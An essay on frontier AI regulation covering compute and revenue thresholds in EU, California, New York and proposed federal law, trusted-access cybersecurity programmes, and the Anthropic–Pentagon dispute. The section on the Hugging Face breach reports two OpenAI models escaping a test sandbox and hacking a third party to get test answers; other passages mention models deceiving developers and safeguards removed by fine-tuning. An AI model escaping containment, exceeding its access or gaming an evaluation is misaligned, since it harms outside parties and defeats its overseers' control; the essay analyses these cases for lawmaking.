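operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

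Compute is useful to lawmakers because developers have to budget for it before they start training, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but they did not think compute alone could measure risk.

A compute threshold is rough even as a filter. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, was trained with only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and competed with leading American models of the time.

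Models also do better when they use more computation on each answer, and that computation does not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024 that reasons at length before it replies. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A developer could also set hundreds of small models to work on one task together, and a threshold for single models would not cover the combination.

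Counting the operations takes judgement too. Developers generate training data with other models and restart failed runs from a saved copy, and they may eventually let models keep learning while customers use them. A law has to specify whether each of these counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to keep some models just under the threshold.

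### Regulating the use

The generality that makes frontier models hard to assess is also an argument for regulating how they are used. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) point out that people can use one model to screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. A hiring tool may discriminate, while a legal assistant may invent facts or leak a client's secrets. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size or compute, and Wang and Barocas argue that rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and effects, and using technical proxies sparingly.

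The case for regulating uses of AI is persuasive for harms such as discrimination, which regulators of employment and lending already understand. But use-based laws can cover a wide range of activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and many business users write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit, insurance or similar services. Because the bill covered small choices leading up to a decision, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm.

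Use-based law fails more seriously when the danger doesn't come from a user. A model may deceive its developer during training or break out of a test before it has any customers, so a law that prohibits particular uses would not apply. Legislators would also have to foresee how AI will be used, while people keep finding new uses for it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

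Company-based rules have the advantage of covering dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy may steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee may sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A developer may also combine two models that would be fairly harmless separately, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens. Company-based rules can also cover internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company, whether or not it ever sells that model. And they avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company would report on all its models regularly.

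A developer might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. Their argument seems right for American companies but is less reassuring for a foreign developer whose accounts no American official can inspect.

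They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They put more faith in strengthening defences, because strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

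Wang and Barocas's criticism of proxies also applies to the Carnegie paper, though they were not responding to it. A research budget is an even worse predictor than compute of whether a product will harm anyone. But the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want company-based rules for the new risks of frontier development and accept some regulation of particular uses. A legislature could follow both by regulating frontier developers as companies and leaving hiring software to the authorities that already deal with hiring.

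### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The presumption has no revenue test, so it applies to small and large companies alike.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer, which has more duties, is one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar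 year.

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's approach before the act was due to take effect in January 2027. The original act covered models that exceeded both the 10^26 compute threshold and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version uses California's criteria for which models are covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute. The National Law Review puts the revenue threshold at $500 million.

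These two state laws therefore use a model to identify the company and then regulate much of what the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this combination as a possible step towards purely company-based law. It still has the defects of using compute as a trigger, but a developer that has crossed the compute threshold once can't avoid the rules by arguing about where one model ends and the next begins.

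U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would cover only companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in a House committee.

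| Law or bill | Line for the model | Line for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | More than $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology |

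Unlike a threshold set in operations, one set in dollars allows more computing as prices fall. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, with no change to the law. This keeps older and cheaper kinds of model from becoming covered, but it also means that a model with the same abilities as a covered one can fall below the threshold once computing gets cheaper.

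The bill's revenue test counts revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill could not cover its developer until 2028. Developers often replace a model within months, so some models would never qualify. This problem disappears if the phrase means all of a company's large systems together. That reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the drafters should make it explicit.

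### Four organisations compared

Four invented organisations illustrate how the thresholds apply. A large laboratory earns $20 billion a year, mostly from models it sells around the world, and spends $10 billion on AI research. It has just trained a new model using 5 × 10^26 operations but has not released it. A small developer with $20 million in revenue has published the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula above. A legal-software firm has fine-tuned Llama 3.1 using another 10^23 operations and earns $50 million a year from the result. A hospital with $2 billion in revenue pays to use one of the large laboratory's older models to summarise patient records.

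| Threshold | Laboratory's unreleased model | Small open-weight developer | Fine-tuning firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, if the laboratory plans to sell it in the EU. Purely internal use probably falls outside. | No. Lighter duties for general-purpose models apply. | No | No. Separate rules for high-risk uses may apply. |
| SB 53 | Yes, with the fuller duties | No | No | No |
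| RAISE Act | Yes, if the laboratory offers its models in New York | No | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The laboratory probably qualifies through its older models. The new one does not. | No | No | No |
| Carnegie sample clause | Yes | No | No | No |

The hospital's revenue is four times the states' threshold, but the threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. If the hospital's summaries left out a patient's allergy, the remedy would have to come from medical regulation and negligence law, which are better suited to such errors.

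The fine-tuning firm's position is more worrying. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough compute to pass the threshold. A firm could take someone else's model, trained with 10^26 operations, remove its safeguards using a tiny fraction of that compute, and still not qualify. The EU has a similar gap. Commission guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as its developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original compute. The legal-software firm used about a quarter of one percent.

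### The Hugging Face breach

Whether rules cover unreleased models became a practical question in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack was carried out by two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release and later deactivated. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some of their usual refusals reduced to show what they could do. The models escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

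Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would cover an incident like the one disclosed. The bill concerns systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never offered the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol meets that condition, because some of OpenAI's partners had been using it since June. However, it earned nothing in 2025, so it would also fall outside the bill if the revenue test applies to each system separately.

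The other difficulty is that the bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no incident to report and that the government had no power to order a shutdown. The government could reply that a test ends where its controlled environment ends, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of it. The bill's definition of red-teaming helps the government because it requires a controlled environment, but the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit. A court could reasonably decide either way, so the government's power to order a shutdown could be in doubt while an attack was still going on.

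The exclusion makes some sense, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that treated every provoked failure as an emergency would discourage testing. The text on Lieu's website is also dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters were probably not thinking about tests with effects outside the test environment. Congress could fix the problem by excluding an incident only while its effects stay inside that environment, and by applying the bill to every large system a covered company runs, including unreleased ones.

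SB 53 covers unreleased models better because it applies once a developer begins training, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. But it does not cover everything that happens at a covered company. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The Hugging Face test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. California would still have to show that the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

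### Dividing duties between developers and downstream firms

When one company trains a model and another adapts it for hospitals or banks, a legislature can put safety duties on either or both. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari analysed this choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a game-theory paper first circulated in 2025. In their model, a regulator first sets a minimum safety level for the general developer, the specialist that adapts its model, or both. The developer then builds the technology, choosing its initial safety and performance, and the specialist improves it for a particular market. The two split the revenue in shares they bargained over beforehand.

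Their main result is that a weak requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings each company 4 in revenue, because customers will pay for it, and *x* units of safety work cost a company *x*². With no regulation, each company does 2 units, because any further work would cost more than it brings in, and the product reaches a safety level of 4.

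If the law requires a level of 3.5 and holds only the specialist responsible, the developer can stop its safety work, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference.

| Requirement | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist must deliver 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
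| Developer must do 3, specialist must deliver 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

In the second case, an inspector who looked only at the finished product would find that it fully complied. In the last case, the requirements make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company had wanted the other to do more safety work but had no way to hold it to a promise. This corresponds to the paper's other main result, that suitable requirements on both companies can benefit both.

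The paper is a good argument against regulating only the use, provided its assumptions hold. It assumes that a regulator can reliably measure and enforce safety, which regulators cannot yet do for frontier models. It also assumes that safety increases revenue, since otherwise the companies would do no safety work for a weak rule to undermine. Customers may pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against an epidemic that would mostly harm other people. Finally, a rule on the specialist alone backfires only if it is weak. In the simplified version, a requirement above 4 would not lower safety, although most of the cost would probably still fall on the specialist.

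### Open-weight and foreign developers

The thresholds in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply to both open-weight and closed models. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment. The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the Kill Switch Act covers developers that release open-weight models. It applies to technology that a company offers through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a file for download is not obviously any of these. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn very little from them. Leaving these developers out may matter less than it seems, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. But the bill also covers companies that operate a large system without having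 trained it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from running an open-weight model for customers might need to be able to shut it down. New York leaves such hosts out. The Kill Switch Act's approach seems better for open models, because the host may be the only party left with any control.

None of these thresholds depends on a developer's nationality. The RAISE Act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, wherever they are based. But in practice, a high threshold exempts many foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below California's 10^26 threshold on estimated compute. DeepSeek-V3 fell below even the European threshold. A foreign developer above the threshold may also publish its model's weights without an office or a customer in the country that wants to regulate it.

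Countries with no frontier developer of their own have an even harder time, because they depend on models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. They might hope that strict European rules would protect them, as the EU's privacy law led many companies to change their systems worldwide. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra risk assessments only for Europe. They also report the reply that safety measures built into the model cost too much to vary by market. Both arguments could be right, in which case European rules that change the model would spread more easily than rules that require documents about it.

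### Incumbents and small dangerous models

Critics of thresholds complain that they protect large companies from competition. Regulation often does, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A cost of $5 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.025 percent for one earning $20 billion. A revenue threshold exempts the smallest companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan give as a reason to set it high. The burden relative to revenue is then heaviest for companies just above the threshold. Lighter duties for companies that have only recently crossed it would reduce the problem, and SB 53 already does this partly by giving smaller frontier developers fewer duties.

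Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can build. A new laboratory funded by investors could train one of the most powerful models before selling anything. SB 53 would count it as a frontier developer but not a large one, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover it. A spending test like the Carnegie clause would cover it, as would the EU's compute threshold if the laboratory brought the model to the European market. Spending is the better test for catastrophic risk, because a company without customers is not necessarily less dangerous.

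The objection that thresholds miss small dangerous models is harder to answer. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also counts a model as a frontier model only if it learns from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, so a model trained entirely on virus genomes would probably not be covered, however much compute its training used.

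Evo 2, a model of DNA that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of California's threshold. Its developers chose, as a precaution, not to train it on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Under the thresholds above, they would not even have had to report the model.

Lawmakers could add a lower compute threshold for particular fields. The revoked 2023 executive order on AI required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold that low also covers harmless academic research, so the duties would have to be light enough for a university laboratory to manage.

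## Who may use the most capable models

A law with well-chosen thresholds would still not settle who may use the models it covers. For hacking and biology, Anthropic and OpenAI now decide this through trusted access, which means releasing a capability only to users whom the developer or a government has vetted. In 2026 both companies published application procedures for their cybersecurity programmes. Neither promises to tell refused applicants why they were refused, and neither describes a way to appeal.

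### Anthropic's partners and tiers

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview, the model it declined to release generally in April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement gave no way for anyone else to get access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

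In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack might affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their software makes sense while places are scarce, but it doesn't help a four-person firm that protects a rural water company.

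Anthropic has kept the June split between Fable, for the public, and Mythos, for vetted users, in its later releases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the newest Fable and Mythos are again the same model, and *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company sends many flagged questions about hacking or biology to less capable models. Vetting therefore determines which filters a customer gets, so Anthropic can give customers different amounts of freedom rather than only choosing whether to release a model.

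Since October, Anthropic has divided cybersecurity users into three tiers. The requirements below come from its *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work; organisations also attest to basic account security | Two days |
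| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Stricter security, background checks and proof of professional standing | Two weeks, though reviews were running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | None |

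The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review. The organisations that Anthropic picked for Project Glasswing in the spring moved into that tier without new approval for current models, so they kept their advantage.

A refused applicant can keep using the public models and may apply again after seven days. In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed factors that might count against an organisation, including work outside defence, an identity that Anthropic couldn't confirm, and a legal environment in which somebody might compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but an applicant cannot find out which applied to its case. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if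 it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for most Blue users, and only organisations approved for Red can get fewer refusals from it. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

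Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI's instructions, they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that could favour large companies or let OpenAI reject almost anyone. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

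OpenAI sometimes lets people retry a failed identity check, but it tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company has apologised for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' access, but it asked them to reapply under current requirements without guaranteeing that they would regain it. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of still being ineligible after passing the identity check. Anthropic had verified the same person at once. This is one unconfirmed complaint, but the researcher's account of support staff who could not escalate the case fits OpenAI's published policy.

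An August version of OpenAI's contract terms lets OpenAI suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. A company that has just seen signs of an attack needs this power, but it is harder to justify giving the customer no way to contest the decision afterwards.

### What a rule would have to specify

A formal rule on access could still let the developer make the first decision but change how it does so. The proposals in this table are illustrative.

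| Element | What the rule would fix | A possible provision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What needs vetting | Help with writing working exploits, whichever model provides it |
| Eligible users | Who qualifies | Any business or individual that meets published criteria for training or experience |
| Identity and purpose | What applicants must prove | Identity documents, plus the system owner's written permission for each test |
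| Records | Who keeps what, and for how long | The user keeps permissions and the developer keeps activity logs, both for one year |
| Refusal | What the applicant learns | The criterion it failed, in writing, by a deadline |
| Appeal | Who looks again | A second reviewer at the company, then an outside body |
| Withdrawal | When access can end | At once in an emergency, with reasons and a review soon afterwards |

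Naming the capability is probably the hardest of these. A list of models would need constant revision, since OpenAI's guidance on who gets fewer refusals from Astra changed within the second half of November. A description of the capability lasts longer but is less precise, because an engineer often has to write a small exploit to prove a flaw is real. Anthropic draws the line between checking a flaw and developing an attack, but some requests will involve both.

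Explaining a refusal also carries a risk, because a dishonest applicant could learn which document to forge next. To limit this risk, the developer could name the unmet criterion to the applicant and show the detailed evidence only to the reviewer. Officials already vet laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens against published requirements, although there are far fewer of these laboratories than there would be applicants to use the most capable models.

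An outside appeal would sometimes require a private company to serve a customer it distrusts. Because that is a real intrusion, a legislature might limit it to companies whose models are well ahead of anything else on sale, since customers who can go to a competitor need the protection less. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals.

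### A small firm applies

Suppose a firm with three testers checks the networks of small hospitals. It registered as a business on 1 February 2026 and applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access on 1 December. One tester holds a recognised certificate in offensive security. The other two each have ten years' experience but no certificate.

The firm has no industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, so it must use Anthropic's route for smaller firms. That route requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. The firm has not been registered long enough and does not have two certified testers. If it meets the security requirements for Defense Access, it will get that tier in the meantime, which lets its staff confirm flaws but not develop attacks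 that exploit them.

The firm can reapply after seven days, but nothing will have changed by then. The earliest useful date to reapply is 1 February 2027, provided a second tester has passed an exam. If Anthropic meets its two-week target, the firm will get an answer in mid-February. It will then need a separate approval to use the model on clients' systems, which takes about another week. The whole process takes roughly twelve weeks. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

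Now suppose a rule accepts either a certificate or five years of documented experience, sets no minimum age for the business, and lets the same application cover work for clients. The developer has 15 working days to decide. On 22 December it refuses, saying the firm has not documented one tester's experience. The firm sends letters from two former employers, and a second reviewer has ten working days to respond. The firm gets its answer by about 7 January, a little over five weeks after it applied. If the reviewer also refuses, the firm can take its case to the outside body.

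The time saved comes mostly from the more generous criteria, and a stricter rule could have excluded the firm permanently. Discretion might also have helped, since Anthropic could waive its one-year requirement for a firm it knew well. The rule's advantage is that the firm learns what was wrong and can correct it without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

### Identity checks modelled on banking

The usual model for vetting customers is the "know your customer" rules for banks. American banks must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, verify them, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. For most corporate customers, they must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company. They must watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed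 a version for cloud computing companies, which would have had to identify their foreign customers and report some large AI training runs.

Identity checks can stop people under sanctions and make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They can expose a shell company whose owners don't match what it claims. They also give investigators a lead after an attack, which may deter some people. But a passport check can't show what its owner intends, and checks don't work well against people who use someone else's identity. An Arizona woman pleaded guilty in 2025 to helping North Korean workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies.

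When attackers are rare, most of the people a check refuses can be honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 20 are attackers. The check stops 80 percent of the attackers and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the honest applicants. It stops 16 attackers and lets in four, but it also refuses about 299 honest people, who make up 95 percent of those refused.

Suppose appeals then admit 90 percent of the rejected honest applicants and, by mistake, two of the rejected attackers. About 30 honest applicants remain shut out, but six attackers have access instead of four. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one approved attacker can do. It could be sensible for Defense Access but reckless for tools that attack power grids, so the standard of proof on appeal should rise with the tier.

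The checks also create risks for honest users. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and may ask for a live selfie. By default, it keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days, and a security team's prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A thief who stole these records could learn both who the users are and which systems are vulnerable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks.

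Some people cannot qualify for access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Security researchers who work under pseudonyms would have to give a company their real names, and people without official documents cannot prove their identity. Banks have also dropped whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because one bad account could cost more than all the good ones earn. Regulators call this de-risking. AI companies would have the same incentive to exclude whole groups if a law punished them for every attacker they admitted but never for refusing a defender.

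Open-weight models are the biggest limit on vetting users, because an attacker can download one without identifying himself. Checks on closed models keep a capability from him only until an open model has it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that they might release them without safeguards. If that is right, vetting will stop giving defenders an exclusive advantage between December 2026 and June 2027. Identity checks would still be useful for each new generation of closed models, but a legislature should not expect them to keep older capabilities from attackers.

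### The case for wider access

Critics of selective access conclude that defenders should get the tools as widely and as early as possible. Software has many more defenders than any company can vet by hand, and an attacker can target the least prepared. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, which is one in a thousand of those who need access even if they number only 200,000.

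Another objection concerns power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent and data, and that two AI companies now helped decide who got that access. A small firm may lose its clients to a larger competitor just because the competitor got approval first.

OpenAI makes part of the same argument. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August, states the aim of equipping trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use such tools at scale. Because the aim is limited to "trusted" defenders, OpenAI still chooses who qualifies.

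The best reply to the critics is that defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Giving everyone the same tools would uncover more flaws without adding people to fix them, and attackers would be searching too. A short head start for the maintainers of widely used software therefore seems justified. It becomes hard to defend once they have had time to release patches, because the small organisations that install them then need help as well.

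Some of that help does not require unrestricted access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes putting the model inside existing security tools. Anthropic now also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A hospital could then benefit from Mythos without employing someone trained in offensive security, and the developer would need to vet only the company that makes the tool.

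### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and the most important dispute over permitted uses in 2026 concerned the US military. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, where the military and intelligence agencies reportedly used them for analysis, planning and cyber operations.

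Later negotiations broke down because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho quote the company's reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic did not consider current models reliable enough for such weapons, and it regarded such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

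On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a military procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

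The designation ended a contract and also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The Pentagon meanwhile arranged for xAI, Google and six other technology companies to supply AI for its classified systems. The military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the military was close to moving all its classified AI work elsewhere.

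Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the procurement statute. She also found that it violated the First Amendment because the government wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson as the dissenter.

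The two courts disagreed partly because they were reading different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that FASCSA requires only a reasonable finding of risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The court did not dispute that the procurement statute requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. Henderson thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

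Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost every AI supplier trains its model and can update it, so this part of the reasoning could apply to most other suppliers too.

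Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination, and they called the later justification a pretext. On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

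Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would exclude much of what defence contractors do, whereas Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions. The public cannot tell which account is accurate without seeing the contract drafts. At the same time, government officials were helping Anthropic decide which organisations could join its most powerful cybersecurity tier.

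### Who should limit military use

Anthropic held that a supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms. A developer knows where its model is unreliable, which should also matter to a general who wants a weapon to work. The former officials argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. OpenAI also sets limits in its terms for government cybersecurity users, allowing defensive work but not offensive operations.

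But company limits are weak protection for the public. The Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified systems by May, so Anthropic's refusal affected whose model the military used and perhaps little else. A company can also change its terms when a large contract is at stake. There is also something troubling about unelected executives deciding which lawful operations a military may carry out, particularly if a dispute about terms arises while soldiers depend on the software.

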